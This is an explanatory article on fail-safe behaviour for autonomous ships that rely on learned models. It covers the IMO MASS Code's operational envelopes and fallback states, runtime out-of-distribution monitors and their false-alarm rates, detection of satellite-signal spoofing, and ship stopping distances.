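# Fail-safe behaviour in autonomous systems that act on learned models

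## What fail-safe means for a machine that acts on a learned model

A fail-safe system is one whose failures leave it in a condition that does little or no harm. Engineers built such systems long before computers. On a train, air pressure in a pipe running the length of the carriages keeps the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them without anyone having to notice it. To design such a system, engineers work out in advance what can break, then arrange the machine so that each breakage moves it towards a safe state.

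Ships, cars and robots increasingly act on learned models, which are software whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. On a ship, a learned model may pick out other vessels in a camera image, predict where they are heading, or choose a course. It can make errors even when nothing is broken, and a list of things that can break does not cover those errors.

Shipping now has an official vocabulary for much of this in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate to some degree independently of human interaction.

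### A dead radar and a misread flag

Suppose a ship's radar fails. The data stop arriving, a self-test reports the fault, and a spare radar takes over. The designers could list this failure in advance, estimate from service records how often it would happen, and pay for the spare.

Now suppose the same ship approaches a buoy flying the blue-and-white flag A of the international signal code, which means that a diver is in the water. The camera is clean and the computer is running normally, but the learned model labels the buoy and flag together as a buoy. The ship passes at a distance that would be safe for a buoy but is too close for a diver.

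Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, distinguish two kinds of trouble. Some problems, such as a lost sensor or a jammed satellite-positioning signal, are technical and foreseeable. Others are rare or ambiguous situations in which the right action depends on what something means. When the researchers showed harbour scenes to vision-language models (learned models that take in images and text together), the models frequently confused diver flags and distant people in the water with buoys or background clutter. The researchers suspect that diver flags are scarce in the models' training data, and acknowledge that they mounted theirs in an unusual way, on a blue buoy. Conventional collision-avoidance software does not solve the problem, because it uses positions, speeds and traffic rules and does not interpret flags.

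Classical fail-safe design copes better with a dead radar than with a wrong label. The most obvious reason is that a dead radar is easy to detect, whereas a wrong label arrives on time and in the same format as a right one. The deeper reason concerns spares and statistics, and Pai (2025) explains it for aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. His example is an emergency braking system in which a neural network detects no-entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, to warn pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted area. Pai assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and transmitting the scene faithfully, so any failure must come from the model or the software around it.

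A trained model that has stopped learning is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If the output is wrong once, it will be wrong every time that input recurs, so restarting the model does not help. A spare radar protects against radar failure because the two radars seldom fail together, but a second copy of the model on another computer will give the same wrong answer to the same image.

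One can still speak of the probability that such a model fails, but the probability has an odd source. Pai defines it as

$$P(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\, P_X(x)$$

where *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the correct response to it, and *X* the set of inputs the model is meant to handle. The term **1**<sub>f</sub>(x) equals 1 when the model gets *x* wrong and 0 otherwise, and P<sub>X</sub>(x) is how often *x* turns up. All the chance is in the last term, which describes the world. Take a model that misses every diver flag and gets everything else right. Where one scene in 10,000 contains a flag, it fails once in 10,000 scenes. Move the ship to a harbour popular with divers, where one scene in 100 contains a flag, and the same model fails a hundred times as often, though nobody has changed a line of it. A failure rate that holds for a radar in both places has no counterpart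 here.

Pai explains that aviation has different safety requirements for hardware and software. Hardware has to meet numerical targets; a failure with minor effects, for instance, may happen no more than once in a thousand flight hours on average. Software has no such targets, and its developers have to show instead that they followed a sufficiently strict process. A learned model is software, but its error rate matters too, and Pai expects regulators to ask for both kinds of assurance.

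The car industry splits the matter between two standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and "functional insufficiencies", where the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that requires only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262 but can still create a hazard by misidentifying an object while all its hardware is intact. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 keeps insufficiencies separate from faults because they need different countermeasures. The same paper describes the standard as vague on how to turn a risk target for a whole vehicle into a performance figure that engineers can check for one component.

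The definitions in Chapter 4 of the MASS Code include no separate term for an insufficiency. IMO defines a failure as "the loss of the ability of an item to perform the specified function", so a model that could never tell a diver flag from a buoy has not failed by this definition. The nearest term is *systemic failure*, an event that arises from flaws or oversights in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions between its parts, and not only from a malfunctioning component. That term also comes close to covering aggregated learned behaviour, which results when designers combine learned parts, when one model learns from the pooled experience of many vessels or people, or when many learned agents act together.

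### Stopping, carrying on, and where the person stands

A fail-safe design gives up some function to avoid harm. For example, an uncrewed ship that loses its link to shore after a security incident might hold a predefined safe state until secure communication returns. A fail-operational design keeps the essential function going after a failure, perhaps at a lower level. Large passenger ships are the established example. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), by the classification society DNV, summarises the Safe Return to Port rules, under which a passenger ship of 120 metres or more must be able to return to port on its own machinery after a fire or flooding, with a safe area for everyone on board. In the MASS Code, IMO combines the two approaches, asking for fail-safe mechanisms in all systems used for MASS operations and an alternative means of operating the ship safely if its autonomous navigation system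 fails.

Fail-safe and fail-operational designs both need a trigger. The misread flag doesn't provide one, so even a ship with excellent versions of both would sail past the divers without activating either.

The other set of terms concerns people. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act without them. Under the Code, a navigation system may draw up a voyage plan but should not be able to use or change one until the master has approved it. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while they supervise and can override it by taking control of the function. A remote operator who watches a ship steer around traffic, with a joystick to hand, is on the loop. People are *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody is following what it does, as when an autonomous navigation system takes a ship across empty water at night with no one watching the screen.

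IMO largely rules out that last arrangement. Its definition of an autonomous navigation system includes navigation without human intervention under specified conditions. But crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over, and a human master stays responsible in every mode of operation.

"Out of the loop" also has a less formal meaning, which is easy to confuse with the formal one. *The MASS Code* (Ramidi, 2026) describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who supervise reliable automation for long periods may lose track of the situation just when they have to step in. This can happen to an operator who is formally on the loop.

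These labels apply to functions more than to ships. One vessel can have a master in the loop for its voyage plan and an operator on the loop for collision avoidance. The adopted definitions don't include a scale with four degrees of autonomy, though press accounts such as *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) often use one to sort whole ships.

### One ship in fog

In this example, a small cargo ship has nobody on board. Its master is ashore in a remote operations centre, from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The distances and speeds are invented.

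The ship has a camera and a learned model that recognises objects in its images. This recognition function has an operational design domain (ODD), which IMO defines as "the design range in which a system can operate as intended". In this example, its ODD covers visibility of two nautical miles or more. The radar tracker's ODD has no visibility limit. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope (OE), which describes its capabilities and limitations and includes the ODDs of all the relevant functions. Under this envelope, the ship may sail in visibility down to half a mile, provided that the radar and the shore link are working and it stays below six knots.

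Fog cuts visibility to a mile and a half. The camera function is now outside its design domain, and a system that meets the Code should be able to detect this. The ship slows to five knots and continues by radar. It is in a *degraded state*, a deviation from normal operation or condition that could lead to a fallback state but has not yet done so.

Paragraph 8.3.3 of the Code governs this moment. A single function's departure from its design domain "should not necessarily result in the MASS deviating from its OE". As long as the ship as an integrated system can stay within its envelope, it is degraded and nothing more. Without that provision every smeared lens would oblige a ship to break off what it was doing, and an unplanned stop in a shipping lane is itself a hazard. The provision does put a lot of weight on whoever wrote the envelope. IMO wants envelopes to cover all reasonably foreseeable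 degraded states, so somebody has to have thought about radar-only sailing in fog before the fog arrives. They also have to have thought about events that impair several systems at once. (The wording wobbles a little here. Normal operation means operation within the envelope, which makes a degraded ship a ship in normal operation, although the definition of a degraded state calls it a deviation from that.)

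If visibility falls to a quarter of a mile, the ship itself is outside its envelope and should enter a *fallback state*, a state defined in advance for when it cannot stay within that envelope. This ship might hold position clear of the traffic and alert the master.

Suppose instead that the ship keeps going at five knots because its software still estimates visibility at one mile. The ship is then in an *unsafe state*, meaning it is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state. If events go beyond what the fallback states provide for, the owner's contingency plans should take effect.

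Fog is an easy example, though, because visibility can be measured and given a limit, and IMO lists it among the conditions an envelope may restrict. The diver flag appears on a clear day, with every written limit satisfied. A longer list of limits would not fix this because, as Christensen and colleagues point out, the range in which a learned model is competent is implicit in its training data, so nobody can simply write it down. The ship heading towards the divers is in normal operation according to the written limits. IMO's definition of an unsafe state also covers a system that is "exceeding capabilities" in a way that could directly cause an accident, and on one reading this would include the ship. If so, the ship has gone from normal to unsafe without passing through any state in which an alarm was due.

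### What the Code covers and when it will bind

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code on 22 May 2026 (National Law Review, *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships*, 2026), and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is not mandatory. It sets out what owners, builders and flag states "should" do, and governments can try it out before a binding version exists.

The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, and their remote operations centres. It applies when the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions, even if people on board are doing other work. IMO excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service, but invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to vessels of less than 500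 gross tonnage, which include many of the small craft researchers use for trials. Morgan reports that the Code will not cover passenger ships until there is more experience.

IMO (2026) plans to develop a mandatory version of the Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030, and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it may have to revisit the date.

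Before then, governments and companies are to report how the Code works in practice during an "experience-building phase". The committee agreed to this phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to draft a framework and left the job for the next session. IMO's letter of invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), schedules that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so in early December the framework does not yet exist. DNV adds that IMO can adopt the mandatory Code before the phase finishes.

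### From detection to recovery

Christensen and colleagues interpret a draft of the Code as calling for a three-part loop of an alert, a fallback manoeuvre and a human override. The loop has five steps if the choice of fallback and the return to normal are made explicit.

1. **Detect.** Something has to register that the ship, or one of its functions, is in trouble. The usual device is a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the data, the model or the behaviour can still be trusted. One thing it may look for is input that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model was trained.
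2. **Choose a fallback.** The ship may have several fallback states, and the right one depends on where it is and what has gone wrong. Road-vehicle standards and older maritime documents speak of a *minimal risk condition*, the stable condition that a system seeks when it cannot continue.
3. **Execute it.** Within the fallback state the ship carries out a fallback manoeuvre, which is a single short movement or simply holding position. A backup controller, simpler than the learned one and easier to verify, may do the steering. An emergency stop is blunter: a command that overrides normal control to halt hazardous motion or remove power.
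4. **Involve a person.** Control passes by handover when the system asks for help, and by takeover when the person steps in unasked. This can come at any point, since an operator may well notice the flag before any monitor does.
5. **Recover.** The ship returns to its envelope and resumes the voyage, by a procedure that its designers should have fixed and tested beforehand. After fog this is mostly a matter of waiting. After a misread flag it is harder, because the same model will misread the same flag again until somebody retrains it or restricts where it may operate.

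## Detecting ambiguous data and situations the model does not know

IMO asks that systems detect when they leave their design domain, and suggests an alert for when a critical system has left it or is about to. The Code doesn't explain how software might detect this. IMO also asks designers to keep the number of alerts low, which conflicts with the suggested alert.

Most runtime monitors compute a score for how doubtful a signal looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The choice of signal limits what a monitor can detect. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that a monitor should look for unfamiliar inputs and also cover the sensors, the context, the flow of data and the model's outputs.

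### When sensors disagree

Two instruments that measure the same thing by different means should agree. A ship can compare its radar echoes with the objects its camera model detects, and both with AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and speed. The score is the difference between two measurements. If the radar shows an echo where the camera model detects nothing, something is wrong, but the mismatch alone isn't enough to determine which of the two is correct.

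Comparing two instruments fails as a check when both depend on the same source. A ship's AIS position comes from its satellite receiver, so comparing the two cannot expose a false satellite signal, which is a real problem at sea. Spoofing imitates satellite signals and produces a false position, while jamming drowns them out and leaves the receiver without one. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) states that detecting jamming from AIS records requires looking for gaps in the transmissions as well as strange movements, and that a strange track can have causes other than interference.

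A heavy ship can move only so far between reports, which gives an independent check on its reported position. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, predicted each vessel's next position with a Kalman filter, a standard method that projects the last estimated position forward at constant speed and heading, then corrects it with the new report. They flagged a report if it was more than 5 km from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. In AIS records from more than 367,000 vessels, they found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One hotspot was in the Red Sea in January 2025, at the place where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground that May after a spoofing incident.

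False alarms were rare. The method flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels in 22 of the world's busiest ports, where no spoofing had been reported. But it misses any displacement under 5 km, any episode shorter than 30 minutes and any interference that affects only one ship. Those limits are acceptable for mapping spoofing worldwide, but not for navigating a narrow channel, where an error of 50 metres matters. Comparing the ship's satellite position with radar ranges to charted landmarks would work better there.

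### Noise, inexperience and confident mistakes

Cross-checks don't help with the buoy that carries a diver flag. Radar and camera agree that something is there, and only the camera model has an opinion on what it is. One option is to use the model's own confidence. A typical classifier computes a score *f*<sub>k</sub> for each class *k* and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

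$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

The largest share serves as the confidence. It requires no extra computation, but it only compares the listed classes with one another. A confidence of 99% for "buoy" means that "buoy" scored far above "boat" and "rock", though the object may be none of these.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network, a very common type, can be almost certain about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its scores change linearly within each one. As an input moves further from the training data, it eventually enters a region that extends without limit, and the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence. At five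 times the distance, the gap is roughly 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. In almost every direction, the confidence tends to 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only increases the distance at which the confidence becomes this high.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give an explanation that fits cameras better. They found that softmax confidence is modestly successful at detecting unfamiliar data, and that its failures come less from extreme inputs than from the network's last layer giving unfamiliar and familiar inputs similar internal values. If a flagged buoy and a plain buoy produce the same values there, no later calculation on those values can distinguish them.

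*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noisy or ambiguous data, such as a blurred shape in haze. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of experience, as with a type of craft that never appeared in training. Sailing closer may resolve the blur, but a sharper image does not make up for the missing training data.

An ensemble, meaning several models trained separately for the same task, offers a way to tell them apart. The usual measure is entropy, *H*, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). For *M* models with predictions *p*<sub>m</sub> and average prediction *p̄*,

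$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the part present in each model's own predictions, which represents noise in the data. The table applies this to four models and three invented scenes.

| Scene | Each model's probability of "buoy" | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
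| Blurred shape in haze | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar craft | 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Buoy with a diver flag | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The method works for the unfamiliar craft but fails for the diver flag. If all four models learned from images with few diver flags, they can all make the same mistake with the same confidence.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty is in principle the wrong thing to measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a model can be uncertain about a familiar input and certain about an unfamiliar one. Larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove this mismatch.

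### Distance from past experience

Another approach is to ignore the model's answer and check whether the system has met anything similar before. Software can turn a scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes get similar lists. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, stored embeddings of a robot's ordinary experience and compared each new one with its closest match. Christensen and colleagues adapted the method to ship cameras, with the score

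$$s(e_t) = 1 - \max_i \frac{e_i^{\top} e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert\,\lVert e_t \rVert}$$

where *e*<sub>t</sub> is the new embedding and the *e*<sub>i</sub> are the stored ones. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a high score means that nothing stored is much like the new scene.

In their version, a vision-language model first describes the image in one sentence, and a second model embeds the sentence. The researchers stored 1,000 ordinary images, scored each against the other 999, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. The monitor flagged all 10 artificially edited anomalies, including a burning dock and floating containers, and about 4% of 100 ordinary test images. Ten anomalies is a small sample, and a burning dock is hard to leave out of a description. If the sentence mentions only "a buoy", its embedding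 will look ordinary even when something unusual is flying from the buoy.

A large distance can also mislead. Li and colleagues object that being far away in a model's feature space is not the same as being out-of-distribution. Unfamiliar scenes are also often harmless, such as a harbour decorated for a regatta, which may resemble none of the stored examples.

The same idea works on a ship's motion. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, trained one network to predict a vessel's next 60 states, one second apart, from its previous 60. A second network had learned to compress and rebuild normal states, and a predicted state counts as abnormal if this network rebuilds it badly. This could give up to a minute's warning. On five simulated vessels with added sensor noise, rudder errors and surges of current, the method reached an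 AUROC (the chance that a random abnormal state scores as more abnormal than a random normal one) of up to 99%. The study used no data from real vessels.

### Written limits, and three monitors on one runway

A monitor can also check directly whether the system is within its design domain by comparing visibility, wind or position with written limits. Engineers can verify these rules as they would any other software, but no written limit detects the diver flag.

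*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested a check of this kind alongside two data-driven monitors. The learned model finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the design domain. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training images. The third compared the model's internal values with those it had produced when it was right in training. Without a monitor, the model made an error in 20% of 2,212 test images, by a strict standard of how closely it had to outline the runway. The percentages below are derived from the published rates.

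| Monitor | Share of the model's errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the model | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

Catching half the errors is only slightly better than chance here, because a monitor that rejected 41% of images (last column) at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The model was still wrong on about 18% of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20% of all images. Only the monitor inside the model did clearly better than random rejection.

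Dario and colleagues chose simple monitoring techniques to illustrate their categories, and they conclude that these reject too many good images for safety-critical use. Because the techniques were simple, better ones surely exist. They also found that only 64% of the dataset's training images fell inside the design domain they had written, and they removed the rest before training. Training data can therefore fail to match a system's written limits even before the system is deployed.

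### Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold on *held-out* data, which they kept back from training. Conformal prediction is a popular way to do it because it comes with a guarantee. Take *n* normal runs, compute a score for each, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α. The threshold is

$$\hat q = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

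where *s*<sub>(k)</sub> is the *k*-th smallest score and the brackets mean rounding up. A new normal run will then exceed the threshold with probability at most α.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes a case with 19 successful robot runs and α = 0.05, so *k* = 20 × 0.95 = 19 and the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a twentieth normal run is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to take any rank among the twenty, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest and causing a false alarm. By the same reasoning, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration scores.

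The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. Summer voyages from one harbour aren't exchangeable with winter voyages from another. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the surroundings all weaken the guarantee, so long deployments may need fresh calibration. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), robots face new tasks with thresholds calibrated on old ones, so the assumption holds only approximately. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that adding deliberately altered scenes to training and calibration makes failure detection more robust to changed conditions. This is sensible, but it works best if the alterations match the changes the system later meets.

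Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised any alarm would satisfy it perfectly.

### Thirty-six false alarms a day

Suppose a ship's monitor makes one check a second for 10 hours a day, which is 36,000 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, it raises 36 false alarms a day. Suppose also that a real anomaly occurs once every ten days and the monitor catches 90% of them, raising one alarm each time. That is 0.09 real alarms a day, so the share of alarms that are real is

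$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 36} \approx 0.25\%$$

or about one in 400. Catching every anomaly would raise the share only to 0.28%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 400,000 checks. The ship-camera monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested had a rate of about 4% and made one check every one or two seconds. At that rate, 10 hours would bring between 720 and 1,440 false alarms.

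A persistence rule reduces the number of false alarms by requiring several suspicious checks in a row. Errors in successive checks are not independent, because the images are nearly identical and low sun on the water lasts longer than a second. If they were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.001³, and the hypothetical ship would have a false alarm about once every 28,000 days. Suppose instead that each false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring at the next check. The 36 daily alarms would form about 18 episodes, of which four or five would last for at least three checks. About 2% of alarms would then be real, if the rule causes no missed detections.

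Requiring an anomaly to persist before raising an alarm may well make a monitor miss some hazards, since a hazard has to stay in view long enough to count. Raymaker and colleagues required 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window to be anomalous before they confirmed an episode, which is far too slow for detecting a person in the water. Repeated checks can also give a monitor more chances to catch a lasting hazard, but only if the monitor's misses vary from one image to the next.

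Engineers can instead calibrate on whole runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that sets the threshold from the highest score in each calibration run. With α = 0.05, at most one normal voyage in 20 would produce any false alarm, however many checks it contained. The paper calls this approach conservative, and the higher threshold misses more real anomalies.

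### A fast monitor and a slow one

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues proposed tolerating false alarms from a lightweight monitor and having a slower model check the alarms. The monitor used the embedding comparison and ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. An alarm triggered a large language model, which received a description of the scene and a list of prepared responses, and either chose a response or let the robot continue.

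The researchers tested the slow stage on written descriptions of scenes that an air taxi might meet. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. The much smaller Llama 2 called for a response to 52% and 46%, little better than chance. Both models are long out of date. If the GPT-4 figures held for the invented ship, its 36 false alarms a day would fall to 3.6 before any persistence rule was applied, and about 2% of alarms would be real.

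The more durable idea concerns the time that slow reasoning takes. From the moment of the alarm, the robot's planner keeps a route open to each available recovery area until the answer arrives. In 500 simulated drone scenarios, the drone always reached the area that the language model had chosen. A planner that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded 15% of the time, and one that prepared fallback plans but ignored the delay succeeded 23% of the time. (Success here means getting to the chosen area, whether or not the choice was wise.)

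The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. In the team's timing tests, GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. The method guarantees safety only if designers can put an upper limit on the delay and the machine can keep its options available for that long. A ship at five knots covers about 50 metres in 19 seconds, so slow craft in open water can wait for an answer more easily than drones can.

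### Whether a monitor shares the model's blind spots

A learned monitor may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, especially if both learned from the same images or the monitor reads the model's internal values. Dario and colleagues have the clearest evidence of this. On clean runway images, the monitor that read the model's internal values was the most efficient of the three monitors. When they added heavy visual noise, the model was wrong on 82% of the images, and that monitor caught only 6% of the errors.

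The monitor of image properties caught every error under heavy noise, but only by rejecting every image. Under light noise it rejected nearly every image, although the model got 68% right. The two monitors therefore had different weaknesses, and combining them helped, but the combination rejected many images.

On the clean images, the three monitors showed little sign of missing the same errors. Together they caught 48% of the errors, while fully independent monitors with the same individual catch rates would have caught 51%. This is less reassuring than it seems, because alarms raised at random would also be independent.

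A monitor's independence depends largely on its inputs. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes embedding monitors for drones, cars and cargo boats that receive a list of objects from the vehicle's own perception system. If that system lists a diver flag as a buoy, the monitor can't detect the mistake from the list. Christensen and colleagues avoid this dependence by having a separate vision-language model describe the camera image, though such models often missed diver flags in their harbour scenes too. Radar doesn't share the camera model's training data, but it can't identify a diver flag either.

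Some monitors check a machine's actions instead of its inputs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one called Sentinel, which checks separately for erratic actions that conflict from one moment to the next and for steady actions that make no progress on the task. The second check is needed because a stalled robot's actions can still be consistent. Neither check would catch a ship that mistakes a diver flag for a buoy, because the ship would hold a steady course and make good progress.

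## Fallback states and why stopping is not always safe

An alarm is useful only if the ship can do something safer than carry on. A factory robot arm can usually just stop, but a ship that cuts its engine keeps moving, first under its own momentum and then with the wind and current. It may drift into another ship's path or onto a beach.

### What a ship can do instead of carrying on

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned DNV GL (now DNV) to study the risks of autonomous ships. In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) imagine three identical uncrewed ships that one bridge operator and one engine operator supervise from shore. They give ten examples of *minimum risk conditions*, an older name for fallback states. Some, such as staying moored or breaking off a loading operation, suit a ship in port, and one is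 "controlled beaching". Most are active states, in which the ship keeps its important systems running with reduced capabilities.

A ship under way has six main choices. The requirements and dangers in the table are ordinary seamanship.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Engine control, and enough speed left for the rudder to work | In a strong cross-current or heavy sea, or with faster traffic close behind |
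| Hold position | Thrusters or similar propulsion, a reliable position, and power for as long as the hold lasts | In a narrow channel, or when wind and current are stronger than the thrusters |
| Anchor | Low speed, shallow enough water, a seabed that holds, and an anchor that works without crew | Over cables and pipelines, or close to a shore onto which the wind is blowing |
| Continue on a safe heading | Steering, propulsion and clear water ahead | When the fault is in the sensors or model that would check for clear water |
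| Go to a waiting area | Working navigation and collision avoidance for the whole trip | When the route crosses busy traffic, or the area is already full |
| Drift and signal "not under command" | Signals with their own power supply, and plenty of open water downwind | Near land, shoals or wind farms, or where other ships have no room to give way |

Several fallback states depend on the function that may be faulty. A ship can't safely use a doubtful camera model to reach a waiting area. If the satellite position is false, a ship that uses it to hold position will move off its real position, whereas an anchor holds the ship where it was dropped. The IMO asks in its MASS Code that anchoring gear work autonomously or remotely during fallback states, and that machinery and power supplies support those states even if the link to shore is lost.

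A ship is "not under command" under the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, when exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require. The ship shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day, and other vessels under power must keep clear. An uncrewed ship needs a mechanism to hoist the balls. It is unclear whether a ship qualifies when its engine and rudder work and only its learned model is in doubt.

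None of the six choices is obviously right for the ship approaching the divers. Holding position keeps the thrusters turning near people in the water, and drifting could carry the ship over them. Turning away early would be better, but a person or system must first have understood the flag.

### Thirteen minutes to stop

IMO's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*, resolution MSC.137(76), limit how far a ship may travel in a full-astern stopping test. The distance along the ship's path, from the order to reverse until the ship stops, should not exceed 15 ship lengths. A flag state may raise the limit for ships of large displacement, but to no more than 20 lengths.

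For a ship 200 metres long, 15 lengths is 3,000 metres. At 15 knots, or 7.72 metres per second, and with constant deceleration, the time to stop is

$$t = \frac{2d}{v} = \frac{2 \times 3000}{7.72} \approx 777 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 13 minutes. At 20 lengths it would be just over 17 minutes. A real ship does not slow evenly, so these times are rough.

The standards apply to ships of 100 metres or more and to chemical tankers and gas carriers of any length, so they don't cover most small ferries. The decelerations of the ferry and car below are assumed values, chosen to show the difference in scale.

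| Vehicle | Speed | Deceleration | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m ship at the 15-length limit | 15 knots | 0.01 m/s² | 3,000 m | 13 minutes |
| 40 m ferry | 10 knots | 0.1 m/s² | 130 m | 51 seconds |
| Car on a dry road | 50 km/h (27 knots) | 7 m/s² | 14 m | 2 seconds |

A car can therefore treat stopping as an immediate response, and a small ferry nearly can. For the large ship, stopping is a long manoeuvre during which the surrounding traffic will change. Slowing down early helps a great deal because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With the same deceleration, the ship would need only 750 metres to stop from 7.5 knots.

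Turning is often quicker than stopping. Under the same standards, a ship with its rudder hard over should travel no more than 4.5 lengths along its original course before it has turned 90 degrees. That is 900 metres for this ship, less than a third of its stopping distance. However, the control system has to determine which side is clear before it turns the ship.

The test conditions are also favourable, with deep water, calm weather and a working engine. IMO's *Explanatory Notes to the Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002) attribute stopping distance mainly to the ratio of astern power to the ship's displacement, so a ship that has lost its engine will coast much further. The notes also describe sideways drift during the stop as very sensitive to wind and the ship's prior motion. A planner that assumes a straight stop may therefore leave too little room at the sides. IMO warns that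 the standards can't directly predict performance in other, often more realistic, conditions.

### What IMO asks of a fallback state

Section 8.4 of the MASS Code covers fallback states, which IMO intends for failures or conditions identified at the design stage. This limits what a fallback can cover, because designers don't write entry conditions for situations they didn't foresee.

IMO calls the procedure for entering and recovering from a fallback state the *fallback response*. It has to be fixed in advance and testable. The test plan that a flag state approves should cover fallback states, and simulation may supplement full-scale trials but not replace them. While the ship returns to its envelope, the response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment.

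Each fallback state needs a risk assessment showing that it keeps the situation from getting worse. Depending on the result, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time during normal operations. IMO doesn't define "independent" here. Two states that need the same generator would presumably not qualify, so holding position by thruster and steaming to a waiting area may count as one option on some ships. A fallback state should not bring an "intolerable risk", which IMO defines circularly as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. In practice, the flag state will have to decide which risks it accepts.

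The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it is in one. IMO also suggests an alert for a ship that has left its envelope and can't enter any fallback state. If a lost link caused the fallback, these messages might not reach the shore, and the remote operators would have to treat the loss of contact as an alert.

Under Section 8.5, contingency plans apply when the fallback states are not enough. These plans are part of the shipping company's safety management system and may include help from shore or suspending operations. The company can adjust them as events require, so people regain some freedom to improvise once the predefined responses run out.

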